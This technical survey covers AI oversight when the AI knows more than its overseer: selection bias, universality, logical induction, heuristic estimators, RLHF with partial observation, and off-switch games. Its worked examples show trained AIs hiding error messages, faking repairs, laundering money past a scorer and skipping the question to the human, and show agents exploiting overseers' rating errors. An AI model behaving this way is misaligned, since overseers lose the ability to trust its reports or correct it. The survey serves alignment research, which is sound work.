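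E[f(a*) | O] = r(a*).

The chosen action is worth its rating on average, however long the list is, provided the list carries no information about the overseer's errors. A list that the agent compiled from lines of the oracle's table would carry such information.

If the choice also depends on the agent's information S, we have to compare the rating with E[f(a*) | O, S]. Under the no-change condition, the two are equal for every action, including whichever one the agent picks. If the condition fails, S sometimes shows that an action is overrated, and an agent who proposes that action only in those cases creates a bias. So for a fixed list of actions and a common prior, the no-change condition is necessary and sufficient to protect an overseer against selection of any kind.

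jessicat's weaker condition, that the agent cannot predict the overseer's error, gives less protection if the agent sees the ratings before he chooses. Suppose that each proposal comes with a pair of fair coins, one visible to the engineer and one to the contractor. She rates the proposal at 2 if her coin shows heads and 0 if it shows tails. The true value is one more than her rating if the coins match, and one less if they don't. His own coin tells him nothing about her error. But once he sees the rating he knows her coin too, and can pick out every proposal that she has overrated.

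### The optimizer's curse

This may seem to conflict with the well-known result in Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) that people who choose the option with the highest estimate should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is unbiased. In their example, three options are all worth exactly 0, and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the chosen option falls short of its estimate by that much on average. With 30 options, the shortfall is about 2, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

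The disappointment shrinks when the options really differ, because luck then has less influence on which one ranks first. The 2006 paper understated how much disappointment remains because of a simulation error. Smith and Winkler's *Correction* (2007) gives the following figures for three options.

| Separation between true values | Expected disappointment | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|
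| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

Auctions have a similar problem, called the winner's curse, because the highest bidder is often the one who has overestimated the most. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites a review of classroom auctions in which students bid for a jar worth $8.00 and the winning bid averaged $10.01. The review also reports that groups of three or four bidders made some profit, while groups of six or seven lost money. The bidders had not allowed for the fact that winning would be evidence that they had overestimated.

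The optimizer's curse is consistent with the law of iterated expectation, although the two at first seemed to conflict to a reader of Andrew Gelman's blog post *The optimizer’s curse* (2026). The apparent conflict arises because "unbiased" has two meanings. Smith and Winkler's estimates are unbiased given the true value, so if we measured the same option repeatedly, the errors would average out. The engineer's ratings are unbiased given the evidence, so among all options with the same evidence, the true values average to the rating. People choosing among options know the evidence but not the true values, so they need estimates that are unbiased given the evidence.

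Smith and Winkler propose using a prior for the true values to turn estimates of the first kind into ratings. Suppose that repairs have true values with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the engineer measures each with an error that also has standard deviation 1. By Bayes's rule, she should then halve every measurement. The results below are for somebody choosing one of 30 repairs.

| How the repair is chosen | Average estimate | Average true value |
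|---|---|---|
| Highest measurement, taken at face value | 2.89 | 1.44 |
| Highest Bayesian rating | 1.44 | 1.44 |
| Most overrated repair, picked by someone who knows the true values | 0 | −1.44 |

The first two rows show the same choice of repair and differ only in the forecast. In the last row, the engineer's ratings are as good as before, but the person choosing the repair uses information about the errors in those ratings. Thirty candidates are enough for that person to find a repair that the engineer overrates by 1.44.

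The correction can also change which option wins if some estimates are less reliable than others. A comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* describes ten boxes of gold coins. One is accurately labeled 50. To label each of the other nine, the commenter rolled two 20-sided dice and added the difference to the number of coins inside. The highest of these labels was 60, but all nine boxes contained 45 coins. The nine labels averaged 48.6 and varied about as much as you would expect from the dice alone, so a careful Bayesian would have attributed the 60 mostly to luck and chosen the box labeled 50. An overseer who instead takes estimates at face value will favor the proposals she understands least.

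The remedy depends on an accurate prior. Suppose all 30 repairs are worth 0, but the engineer still believes their values vary as before. Her highest measurement will average about 2.04, so she will rate that repair at about 1.02 on average.

It also depends on seeing all the relevant evidence. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) proves that under "joint selection", where selection acts on the true effect and the data together, a Bayesian reaches the same estimate with or without a model of the selection. It warns that an analyst who estimates an effect using only the experiments that passed a launch test does need a correction. If the engineer's check errs at random each time, a contractor could exploit this by submitting the same bad action repeatedly, with a 63% chance of at least one pass in 100 attempts. An engineer who saw only the pass would rate the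 action at 0.99, while one who had recorded the first failure would know it was bad, since good actions always pass.

### Overseers that grow with the computation they judge

These results still assume an overseer who draws every conclusion her evidence supports. One way to relax this assumption is to give her more computing power than the agent. Christiano takes this approach with universality, which requires an overseer A[C] to epistemically dominate the computation C it judges. If C includes the agent's whole search, A[C] must also know what the agent learned from the candidates it discarded.

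In the comments on *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano says he is aiming for a kind of theorem in which, for some constant k, an overseer with budget kn dominates a computation with budget n. The oracle model shows that a larger budget is not enough by itself, because an overseer with a million times as many queries as the agent still missed the line that mattered.

Christiano's candidates for A[C] give the overseer the missing information in one of two ways. Idealized versions assume perfect optimization. In a debate between two perfect debaters, for example, the one arguing against the worthless number would name its line in the table, and a human judge could check that line with a single query. No real debater could search 10^100 lines, so practical versions rely on hints the overseer gets from the agent's own computation.

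He does not prove that either kind is universal. A practical version would need its idealized counterpart to be universal, and even then he expects to need further ideas. Most of his evidence comes from working through programs that would be hard to dominate. Each of these, like the program that predicts cracks from vibration recordings, searches for a method that predicts known answers well and then applies it to new questions.

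In the easiest case, the method makes deductions from rules such as "Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying". The overseer can follow the deductions, see that the rules explain the known answers, and use Bayes' theorem to conclude that the rules are probably true. The overseer can then draw the same conclusions as the program.

A simulation is harder to match. Suppose the method tracks every atom in a room where Alice and Bob are talking. The simulation may imply a great deal about Alice and Bob, but its output is a list of atoms. The overseer has to find a *bridging hypothesis*, which relates the atoms to people and what they do. Christiano hopes finding one is not much harder than finding the simulation.

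The hardest case Christiano considers is a method that works for no reason people would recognize. His example forecasts the stock market by filling in a large table of numbers to maximize a certain mathematical quantity. An argument for why this works might be far longer than the method, or might not exist. The overseer would have to learn from the method's record that it works, and would also have to learn what each number in the table means. Christiano suggests that the correct interpretation might stand out because it explains both the rules the table obeys and the success of its forecasts. He calls this speculative and has no formal model of Bayesian reasoning in which to test it.

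He is more optimistic about the case where one program designs another. If the overseer understands why the first program expects its design to work, it can start from that understanding when it assesses the second program.

### Trusting one's own later estimates

Another approach starts with a reasoner that takes into account that its calculations are unfinished. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) constructs the algorithm mentioned earlier, which comes to trust its own later probabilities for mathematical statements. The algorithm revises these probabilities each day and treats each one as the market price of a share that pays one dollar if the statement is true. It sets the prices so that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount.

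Many other properties follow from this one. For example, suppose that exactly three statements in every group of seven are true, but finding out which three takes a long calculation. Well before the algorithm can identify the true statements, it learns to give the statements in each group probabilities that add up to about 3.

The property closest to the subject of oversight is a law of iterated expectation for calculation. If E_n is the algorithm's estimate on day n, and f(n) is some later day, then

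E_n(X_n) ≈ E_n(E_f(n)(X_n)),

where the difference between the two sides shrinks to zero as n grows. The algorithm cannot foresee in which direction further thinking will move its estimate, just as the engineer cannot foresee in which direction the gauge will move hers. The theorem has to allow for small errors. As *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* explains, a sufficiently strong reasoner that relied on proof alone and fully trusted its own proofs would be inconsistent, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

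The theorem compares the algorithm only with itself at a later time. It doesn't rule out another agent that has already done the overseer's later calculations and so knows which way the overseer's estimate would move.

The guarantee also applies only to the long run. Garrabrant and co-authors point out that the algorithm would still meet their definition if every probability were set to 0 on the 23rd day. An overseer that met the definition could therefore be completely wrong on the day an agent proposed something dangerous.

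The questions must also arrive in a sequence that some efficient program could generate. Suppose an agent applies a one-way function to 111 followed by 1, then 111 followed by 2, and so on, and submits each output. The algorithm will eventually learn to recognize, as each output arrives, that it came from an input beginning with 111. If the agent instead chooses the rest of each input by tossing coins, no program generates the sequence and the theorem does not apply.

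### Estimating from a list of arguments

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, look for a rule that applies to individual estimates. They write G(Y | Π) for an estimate of the mathematical quantity Y based only on a list of arguments Π. In their running example, Y is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of the integers from 101 to 120. With no calculation, a reasonable guess is 4.5 for each digit, or 90 in total. A proof that the first of these digits is 5 moves the estimate to 90.5. Proofs for all 20 digits bring it to the true value of 78.

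This notation gives us a version of the no-change condition for reasoners who have not worked everything out:

G(f(a) | Π_O, Π_S) = G(f(a) | Π_O),

where Π_O is the overseer's list of arguments and Π_S is the agent's. It fails in the example if the agent has worked out the first digit and the overseer has not, since her estimate would move from 90 to 90.5.

Iterated estimation, which came up earlier in its simplest form, requires less. In full, if a list Π contains a shorter list Π′, then

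G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

An overseer who has seen no proofs should expect her estimate to be 90 after seeing the first one, even though it will actually be 90.5. A related property, *error orthogonality*, requires the error in her estimate to be uncorrelated, as far as she can tell, with any estimate based on arguments she already has. If the two were correlated, she could use the other estimate to improve her own.

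Nobody has found a satisfactory estimator with these properties. One problem is that an estimator could satisfy iterated estimation just by recognizing when it is asked to predict its own later estimate and returning its current one. Christiano and colleagues do not know whether adding other natural requirements would rule this out.

They therefore tried a more concrete requirement, called *accuracy*. Over a specified collection of problems, the estimator's errors must average zero and be uncorrelated with certain simpler estimates. Linear regression achieves this in principle, but can require too much computation. For one natural problem, the expected product of many correlated normal variables, they prove that finding an accurate linear combination of just two estimates is "#P-hard", meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a large logical puzzle.

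In their other test, Christiano and colleagues estimated the *permanent* of a table. If the table shows which workers can do which jobs, the permanent is the number of ways to give each worker a different job that they can do. Regression on three sensible estimates sometimes produces a negative number. Multiplying two of the estimates and dividing by the third is more natural and never gives a negative number, but the errors don't average to zero. The choice of which problems to average over is also arbitrary. They conclude that accuracy is not an adequate substitute for the original properties, and they have no other formal property that they find satisfactory.

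They also leave open what an estimator should do with cherry-picked arguments. In the square-root example, nine of the 20 digits are 5 or more, and these add up to 60. Suppose the contractor proves only those nine. An estimator that ignores how he chose them will put 4.5 for each of the other eleven digits and arrive at 109.5. If he proved only the low digits instead, the estimate would be 58.5, even though every proof is correct in both cases. In the first case, an engineer who knew his rule for choosing digits would infer that each missing digit lies between 0 and 4, and would estimate 60 + 11 × 2 = 82.

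One possible fix is to penalize an argument for every calculation it contains, which favors short explanations over long lists of selected results. Christiano and colleagues expect this to help people search for good arguments, but don't expect it to stop an estimator from being fooled by bad ones.

If a good estimator existed, an overseer could use it to detect an action that passes a check for the wrong reason. Suppose an AI financial assistant scored well throughout its training because it made sound investments, but now scores well because it launders money in a way that the scoring doesn't detect. The overseer would estimate the new score using only the arguments that explain the assistant's success in training. Because those arguments concern sound investments, the estimate would be low, and the gap between it and the actual score would alert the overseer. To pursue this, Christiano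 and colleagues proposed statistical models of a neural network's internal activity in place of written arguments. They still needed a class of models rich enough to explain whatever a network does, and a way to measure how good an explanation is.

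## Training and shutdown decisions when the overseer knows less

An overseer may have to train an AI on her ratings, or decide when to switch it off, even though the AI knows things that would change her estimates. Researchers have modeled both situations and calculated what the AI would do.

### Training on what the human saw

Many AI companies train models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People compare pairs of a model's attempts at a task, a program uses their choices to infer a score for each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when people see only part of each attempt.

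In their model, the AI sees everything that happens. The human sees only some of it, such as a log file, and forms beliefs about the rest. Her rating of an attempt is its average value under those beliefs. She doesn't always choose the attempt she rates higher. The probability that she prefers the first of two attempts is

1 / (1 + e^(−β × difference in ratings)),

where β measures how consistent she is. If β is 1 and she rates the first attempt one point higher, she chooses it 73% of the time. With enough comparisons, the program can work back from these percentages to the differences between her ratings, so the randomness in her choices does no lasting harm. But these are still only her ratings, and training on them produces whatever behavior looks best to her.

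In one example, an AI installs a graphics driver, which is worth 1. It can then try to install CUDA, a set of programming tools worth another 10. A failed attempt subtracts 5, or 6 if the AI uses a command that hides the error message, because the human dislikes hidden failures. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, she can't tell whether the AI stopped after the driver or hid a failure. Suppose she thinks the two are equally likely, and that the installation works half the time.

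| After installing the driver, the AI | True value | Her average rating |
|---|---|---|
| stops | 1 | −2 |
| tries CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| tries CUDA and hides any error | 3 | 4.5 |

Training therefore produces an AI that hides errors. Logging them would earn a higher rating only if the overseer put the chance of a hidden failure above 5/6 whenever the log showed no errors.

Greater suspicion can cause a different failure. Suppose the CUDA installation works only 10% of the time, so the AI should stop after installing the driver. If her suspicion is 90%, she rates stopping at −4.4, although it is worth 1. Trying CUDA and logging any error is worth −2.5, and she rates it correctly. The AI therefore learns to attempt an installation that will probably fail, to show that it isn't hiding anything. No level of suspicion leads it to stop if the chance of success is above zero but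 below one third. Trying CUDA and hiding any error produces the same log as stopping when the installation fails, but shows a success when it works, so its average rating is always higher than that of stopping.

Lang and colleagues define these two failures by comparing the trained AI with one that behaves in the truly best way:

- *Deceptive inflation* means that the human overestimates the trained AI's work by more on average, and that its average rating is higher.
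- *Overjustification* means that the human underestimates the trained AI's work by less on average, but that its work is worth less.

A doctoral student is overjustifying if they spend a whole meeting proving that they did last week's work and leave no time to plan the next step.

They prove that if the truly best behavior doesn't earn the highest rating, whatever worse behavior does earn it must show at least one of these failures. The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same observations. Its proof rests on an identity that holds for any behavior:

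average rating − average true value = average overestimate − average underestimate.

The trained AI has a higher rating and a lower true value than the best AI, so the left side is larger for the trained AI. The right side must also be larger, so either the overestimate has grown or the underestimate has shrunk. When the AI hides errors in the first example, both sides rise from 0 to 1.5.

Because this AI sees everything, the no-change condition would require the human to rate every attempt at its true value. If the condition held, both kinds of error would be zero and neither failure could occur.

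The human can't always prevent the failures by answering strategically. In an example adapted from Lang and colleagues, a contractor can leave an old bearing alone, pretend to replace it, or really replace it. Pretending is worth no more than leaving it alone, but the engineer can't tell a fake replacement from a real one. A real attempt sometimes fails, and she can then see the old bearing still in place. The program has to give real and fake replacements the same score however she compares the results, so the contractor never has a reason to do the real work. If that score is higher than the score for an old bearing, he will always pretend, because pretending never fails. If it is lower, he will leave the bearing alone.

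The overseer could rate an AI correctly on average if she knew exactly how it behaved and reasoned perfectly. If she knew that it always tried CUDA and hid errors, she would treat a silent log as a sign of failure, and her average rating would fall from 4.5 to the true value of 3. Lang and colleagues consider such complete knowledge and perfect reasoning unrealistic.

### Recovering values from mistaken ratings

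A program could correct for the human's mistakes if it were given what she believed on seeing each log. Lang and colleagues show when this works, using a second example in which an AI installs the programming language Python and then perhaps NumPy, a library for numerical work. Python is worth 1 and NumPy another 5, while a failed attempt at NumPy is worth −1. A successful installation normally leaves no message, so the log looks the same as if the AI had skipped NumPy. The AI can choose to report success in a long message, but reading it is worth −1 to the human.

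Suppose the installation works half the time, and the human thinks there is only a 10% chance that a silent log means success. Installing NumPy quietly is the best choice, worth 3, but she rates it at 0.75 on average. She rates the version with the long message at 2.5, so ordinary training leads the AI to overjustify.

However, her ratings contain enough information to recover the true values. She rates a failed attempt to install NumPy alone 1 point below an empty log, so a failure must cost 1. She rates Python followed by a visible failure the same as an empty log, so Python must be worth 1. Finally, she rates the ambiguous log at 1.5. If she believes there is a 90% chance that it means Python alone and a 10% chance that it means both, then

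0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × x = 1.5,

so both together are worth 6. The program finds the value of a quiet success although she has never been sure of seeing one.

The same method fails for CUDA. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the AI was set to hide errors, so the program can learn only the average value of these two cases from her ratings. If she thinks they are equally likely, the program could value one case 100 too high and the other 100 too low and still match all her choices. It might then train the AI to hide errors.

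In general, if the overseer's beliefs are known, her choices determine the true values, up to a constant, exactly when any other change to those values would alter at least one comparison. Small errors in the assumed beliefs then cause only small errors in the values. Lang and colleagues tested the method on four simulated cases in which ordinary training chose the wrong behavior. The method chose correctly in three, although they attribute one success to luck because the overseer's ratings had not determined the values.

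### Modeling what the evaluator believes

For realistic tasks, nobody could write down a person's probability for every possible sequence of events. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, instead describe each attempt by its *features*, the qualities that matter to the human:

true value = sum over features of (strength of the feature) × (weight she gives it),

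rating = sum over features of (strength she believes it has) × (the same weight).

They cite an experiment in which people watched a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Some people rewarded the wrong behavior because they thought the hand had grasped the ball when it was only in front of it. A program that accounted for what they believed could have treated their approval as approval of grasping.

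Suppose an engineer rates two bridge repairs. She gives the first a 25, believing that it includes fresh paint and a new bearing, and the second a 10, believing that it includes only fresh paint. A new bearing must therefore be worth 15 to her. If the first repair actually has no new bearing, it is worth only 10. But if she had believed that every repair she rated included both features, we could infer only their combined value from her ratings.

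The basic version of the method assumes that the program knows which features matter, how strongly the human believes each is present, and how strongly each is really present, so only the weights are unknown. Knowing which features are really present is a strong assumption, because the overseer's difficulty was that she could not see whether the bearing was new.

To assume less, Lang and Forré allow the program to use a broader model that *covers* the correct one, meaning it can represent every combination of true values and ratings that the correct model allows. If the ratings leave no ambiguity within the broader model, it recovers the same true values. One way to achieve coverage is to find features that can be translated into the human's features by a linear formula that also fits her beliefs. Lang and Forré suggest looking for such features inside large AI models, where researchers have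 used linear formulas to identify concepts that people recognize. They call the proposal preliminary and leave testing it to future work.

### When an AI has reason to defer

An AI can also be trained to want what the human wants. It may then have to decide whether to ask her before acting. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and co-authors modeled this decision in 2017 as the *off-switch game*. In the game, the human knows everything relevant, including her own preferences, but the AI is unsure what she prefers.

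Suppose the AI thinks an action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to its overseer and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting without asking her is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. Asking her first is worth 6 on average, because she will allow the action only if it is good. The AI therefore has reason to leave its off switch working.

This reason can disappear if the AI knows something the human doesn't. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) give each party private information. The AI can act without asking, ask the human first, or switch itself off. If it asks, the human either allows the action or switches the AI off. Asking carries no penalty, and both receive the same payoff.

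In the main example, the human wants to delete some files. She knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and the AI knows whether its deletion program is designed for old or new systems. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the program is worth 0.

| Her system | Running an old program | Running a new program |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

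If the AI always asks, she should refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. They do better if the AI runs old programs without asking and asks only about new ones. The average payoff is then 1.75, the highest possible without exchanging information. If they could pool what they know, they would get 2.

Garber and colleagues prove that if the human's information is sufficient for the AI's, in the sense defined earlier, always asking the human is optimal for the AI. This extends the 2017 result to humans who don't know everything. If instead the AI's information is sufficient for the human's, the AI never needs to ask.

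Blackwell dominance is not enough to make always asking optimal, as version B of the footbridge shows. Suppose the human has the 90% accurate survey, the AI has the 70% accurate test hole result, and not building is worth 0.15. Always asking gives an average of 0.525. If the AI instead builds without asking after a good test hole result, the average rises to about 0.535. This is because the human would refuse to build at sites where the survey is bad and the test hole is good, but the ground is good at 20.6% of them.

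### More information and less deference

If the human and the AI choose the best possible pair of strategies, giving either of them more information cannot reduce their payoff, because they can ignore it. The same is true of letting them send more messages.

Defining when one arrangement is more informative than another takes more care for a pair than for one person. Suppose a human and an AI each see a different fair coin, and an action is worth 2 if the coins differ and −1 if they match. Without talking, they can get at most 0.75 on average. If we instead tell the human only whether the coins differ and tell the AI nothing, they can average 1. Together they have less information about the coins, but the human now has information that combines both. Garber and colleagues therefore count one arrangement as less informative than another only if we can produce it from the other by adding noise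 to each party's observations separately, perhaps using a random choice that does not depend on what either has seen.

More information can nevertheless make the AI ask less often. Garber and colleagues show this with another version of the file deletion game, in which all six combinations are equally likely.

| Her system | Running program A | Running program B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
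| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If the human sees only the first digit of her version number, the AI should always ask. She agrees only on version 2.0, and the average payoff is 1. If she sees the full number, the AI should run program A without asking but ask about program B, which she allows on versions 1.1 and 2.0. The average payoff rises to 1.33, compared with 1.17 if the AI always asked, but the AI now asks only half as often.

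If the AI asks only about program B, the human can infer which program it has from whether it asks. Her more detailed information makes this inference useful, because she can now allow B on version 1.1 and still refuse it on version 1.0.

Giving the AI less information can also reduce deference. In another example, an AI offers to fix a programmer's code. If it can tell whether the code has few, some or many bugs, it should ask unless there are many. If it can't tell some from many, it should ask only when there are few.

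Even letting the AI send messages before it acts can have this effect. The next example adapts one from Garber and colleagues, with one payoff raised slightly to break a tie in their printed figures. The human's four observations are equally likely, and not acting is again worth 0.

| Human sees | AI sees X (10%) | AI sees Y (10%) | AI sees Z (80%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | −80 | −1 |
| 2 | −80 | 40 | −1 |
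| 3 | −80 | −80 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 80 | 80 | 10 |

| Messages available to the AI | Best plan for the AI | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | Always ask | 6 |
| Two | Tell her whether it sees X or Y, but act without asking on Z | 7.9 |
| Three | Report what it sees and always ask | 8.3 |

With two messages, the AI asks in only 20% of cases. It uses the messages to distinguish X from Y, where a mistake would lose 80, and has none left for Z, where the stakes are low. An AI that always asked could earn at most 7.8 with two messages. With three messages, the AI can report everything it has seen, and always asking is again optimal.

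More information never reduces these payoffs as long as the human takes into account what the AI's question reveals. Garber and colleagues also study a human who ignores what it reveals and decides based only on what she has seen. In that case, giving the AI more information still can't reduce the payoff, but giving her more information can. Suppose the following six cases are equally likely.

| Her system | Running program A | Running program B |
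|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | −4 | −4 |
| Version 1.1 | −5 | 6 |
| Version 2.0 | 6 | 6 |

If the human sees only the first digit of the version number, she refuses on version 1 and agrees on version 2. The AI's best policy is then to ask about program A and run program B without asking, for an average payoff of 2.33. If she sees the full number, she also agrees on version 1.1, because the two programs average 0.5 there. But this means she allows A on version 1.1, which loses 5. The AI's best response is to ask about both programs, and the average payoff falls to 2.17. If she had known that the AI was asking only about A, she would have refused on version 1.1.

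### When each party knows half of what matters

*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, July 2026) presents a model in which only the human knows what she wants and only the AI knows how good its proposed action is.

In Tong's example, a warehouse robot proposes to take an item quickly from a high shelf. The robot's sensors show whether a shelf bracket has partly collapsed, but the operator can't see this. If it has, there is a 70% chance that the stack will topple, for a loss of 1,000, and a 20% chance that the item will fall, for a loss of 700, so the proposal is worth −840 on average. If the bracket is sound, the proposal is worth 430.

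These figures apply to an operator who minds such accidents. The robot assigns a 50% probability to her being this type. The only other type would never want to stop it. The robot can go ahead, or it can ask and incur a penalty of 100. If it asks, she can trust it to continue or step in with no further penalty. Stopping the robot is worth 0.

In the best joint plan, the robot asks only when the bracket is bad, and an operator who minds accidents stops it whenever it asks. When the bracket is bad, asking costs 100 and has a 50% chance of saving 840, for an average gain of 320. The plan is worthwhile if the chance that she minds accidents is above 100/840, or about 12%. This threshold doesn't depend on how common bad brackets are, because the robot asks only when it has found one.

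Now suppose the operator is short-sighted and doesn't treat the question as evidence. She thinks 30% of brackets are bad, so she expects the proposal to be worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 and would trust the robot even if it asked. The robot knows this, so it goes ahead to save the cost of asking, even though it shares her goals and knows the bracket is bad. She would step in only if she thought more than about 34% of brackets (430/1,270) were bad.

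The harm is therefore avoidable when the chance that she minds accidents is above 12% and she thinks at most 34% of brackets are bad. Tong calls this region a "slab". If the chance is below 12%, asking isn't worthwhile under either rule. If both figures are above these thresholds, the robot asks about bad brackets and the operator stops it under both rules.

If the robot repeatedly makes the same proposal under the same conditions, even a short-sighted operator can learn from accidents. How quickly depends on how clearly the outcomes distinguish bad brackets from sound ones. Suppose the average payoffs stayed the same, but alarms went off on 20% of attempts with a bad bracket and 10% with a sound one. Tong's bounds imply that an operator who started at 30% would need between 4 and 20 attempts on average to pass 34%.

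The robot could speed this up by asking every time the bracket is bad. Tong considers an operator who understands the question but adjusts her decisions only from the next round. In the first round, the robot incurs the penalty for asking and the accident can still happen, but after that an operator who minds accidents will stop it. If each round counts for 90% as much as the one before, this plan beats never asking when the chance that she minds accidents is above about 13%. Tong has not found the best plan for repeated rounds.

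### Shared goals, rationality and agreed rules

The models differ in what the AI wants and in whether the human learns from its behavior.

| Model | What the AI wants | Does the human learn from how the AI behaves? |
|---|---|---|
| Training on partial observations | A high rating | No, she has fixed beliefs about what each log means |
| Off-switch game, best pair of strategies | What she wants | Yes, because she knows when the AI asks |
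| Off-switch game, human who ignores the question | What she wants | No |
| Warehouse, best joint plan | What she wants | Yes, because she knows that asking means danger |
| Warehouse, short-sighted operator | What she wants | No |

Where the human does learn from the AI's behavior, the two must also agree on a plan in advance to get the best results. In the coin game, one optimal plan avoids acting when both coins show heads, and another avoids acting when both show tails. If the human follows one plan and the AI follows the other, their average payoff falls from 0.75 to 0, even though they want the same thing.

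The conclusions about training depend less on whether the human is rational. The identity relating ratings to true values holds whatever she believes, so an irrational evaluator can also cause deceptive inflation or overjustification. Recovering her values is harder because it requires a correct model of her beliefs and of how she makes choices.

The argument for letting an AI act without asking depends most on shared goals. The deletion AI gained from running old programs on its own only because it wanted what the human wanted. If it instead gets a private benefit of more than 5 each time a program runs, it will run everything without asking, and the human's average payoff will be 0.5. If she can force it to ask every time, she gets 1 whatever it wants.

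| Rule | AI shares her goals | AI gains more than 5 from each run |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides when to ask | 1.75 | 0.5 |
| AI must always ask | 1 | 1 |

If these are the only two possibilities, she should let the AI decide only when she puts the chance that it shares her goals above 40%. Garber and colleagues add that a payoff table may omit some of what people care about, so a plan that maximizes the stated payoffs can still be undesirable if it involves disabling an off switch.

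## Ways to pass the agent's information to the overseer

An overseer who fails the no-change condition can try to meet it by learning more from the agent before she rates his proposal. If M is everything she receives from him, she then needs

E[f(a) | O, M, S] = E[f(a) | O, M]

for every action he might propose. Handing over all of S always satisfies this equation. But the agent may prefer to keep some of S to himself, and the rest may be too long for her to read or too technical for her to understand. Practical methods replace S with something easier to use, and they also have to give the agent a reason to supply it honestly.

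### Paying the agent to explain

A contractor sometimes gains by showing his evidence. When he finds a crack in the bearing but the strain gauge gives no warning, the engineer, who doesn't know about the crack, rates repainting at 8.2. If he shows her a photograph of the crack, she rates replacement at 15, so he shares the photograph and proposes replacement, which is the right repair.

But he has an incentive to hide the bad news if it lowers the best rating he can get. Suppose this bearing is hard to reach, so replacing it is worth only 5 even if it is cracked. He then gets 5 if he shows the photograph and 8.2 if he hides it and proposes to repaint.

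The engineer can sometimes prevent this by treating a missing photograph as evidence of a crack. A contractor who finds a sound bearing wants to photograph it, because the photograph raises the rating for repainting from 8.2 to 10. If she knows that he inspects every bearing, she can infer from a missing photograph that he found a crack. But suppose he inspects only half of them and she can't tell which. Of 68 bridges with quiet gauges, he photographs sound bearings on 32, which leaves 36 without a photograph, including 4 with a crack. She rates repainting at 6.7 on each of those 36 bridges, so he still does better by hiding a crack than by showing it.

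Christiano raised the possibility of rewarding the agent for explanations. The agent would choose an action and an explanation together, and its reward would be the overseer's rating plus a bonus for how informative the explanation is. Saunders points out in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* that the two parts of the reward can conflict. The agent may choose actions that seem good and withhold the explanation, or choose actions that are easy to explain well but not especially good.

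Changing the size of the bonus may not help. Suppose the engineer takes silence at face value and pays b for each unit of information. A report of a crack counts as one unit, so the contractor at the hard-to-reach bearing hides the crack if b is below about 3.2. At another bridge, where both parties can see that the bearing is sound, repainting is worth 10 and needs no explanation, while an experimental coating is worth 4 and needs two units. The contractor proposes the coating if b is above 3. A small bonus therefore lets him omit bad news, a large one leads him to choose a repair because it takes more explaining, and a bonus of 3.1 causes both mistakes.

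Saunders proposes that the overseer rate each action before reading its explanation, using what she has learned from all earlier explanations, and give a bonus only for information that is new to her. If an agent finds a bad action that looks good, its best option is to propose it and explain the trick. This earns a high rating and a bonus the first time, but the second time the overseer recognizes the trick and gives neither. Saunders treats each proposal as a separate episode in training, so the agent has no reason to save a trick for later.

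The overseer accepts one bad action to learn about each trick, and she benefits only if the explanation applies to other cases. She can use "The gauge misses cracks on the side away from the sensor" when she checks any bridge, but "This bearing has a crack" doesn't help her evaluate the next bearing. Saunders acknowledges that the scheme does not help with deceptive actions that the agent cannot explain in general terms. The scheme also makes training harder, because the agent gets a high reward for each kind of explanation only once. And an agent may be able to use a trick for some time before it can explain it well.

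### Exchanging estimates

If the agent's evidence is too long or too technical to hand over, he can give the overseer his estimate instead. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) shows the basic result about such exchanges, which is that if two people share a prior and their probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities are equal, even if they rest on different evidence. A fact is *common knowledge* between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that, and so on.

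The proof uses a partition for each person, which groups together the worlds that person can't tell apart. The set of worlds that common knowledge leaves open consists of complete groups from the contractor's partition. If his estimate is common knowledge, it is the same in every one of those groups, so it equals the event's probability over the whole set. The set also consists of complete groups from the engineer's partition, so by the same reasoning her estimate must equal that probability.

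Knowing each other's estimates is not enough to make two people agree, as this adaptation of Aumann's example shows. Suppose the county has chosen one of four equally likely sites, A, B, C or D, and the ground is good at A and D. The contractor knows only whether the site is one of A and B or one of C and D. The engineer knows only whether it is D. If the site is A, the contractor puts the chance of good ground at 1/2 and the engineer puts it at 1/3. Each can work out the other's estimate, yet they disagree. The engineer doesn't know that the contractor knows her estimate, because for all she knows the site is C, and then he would think it might be D, where she would be certain the ground is good.

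They can resolve the disagreement by telling each other their estimates. She says "1/3", which tells him nothing new, and he says "1/2". If the site had been C, her statement would have ruled out D for him, and he would have said "0". She can therefore rule out C, and her estimate rises to 1/2.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, prove that this procedure always ends in agreement if both people share a prior and have finite partitions. It can take many steps without visible progress. For any number n, they construct an example in which both people repeat the same conflicting estimates for n − 1 steps and agree only at step n.

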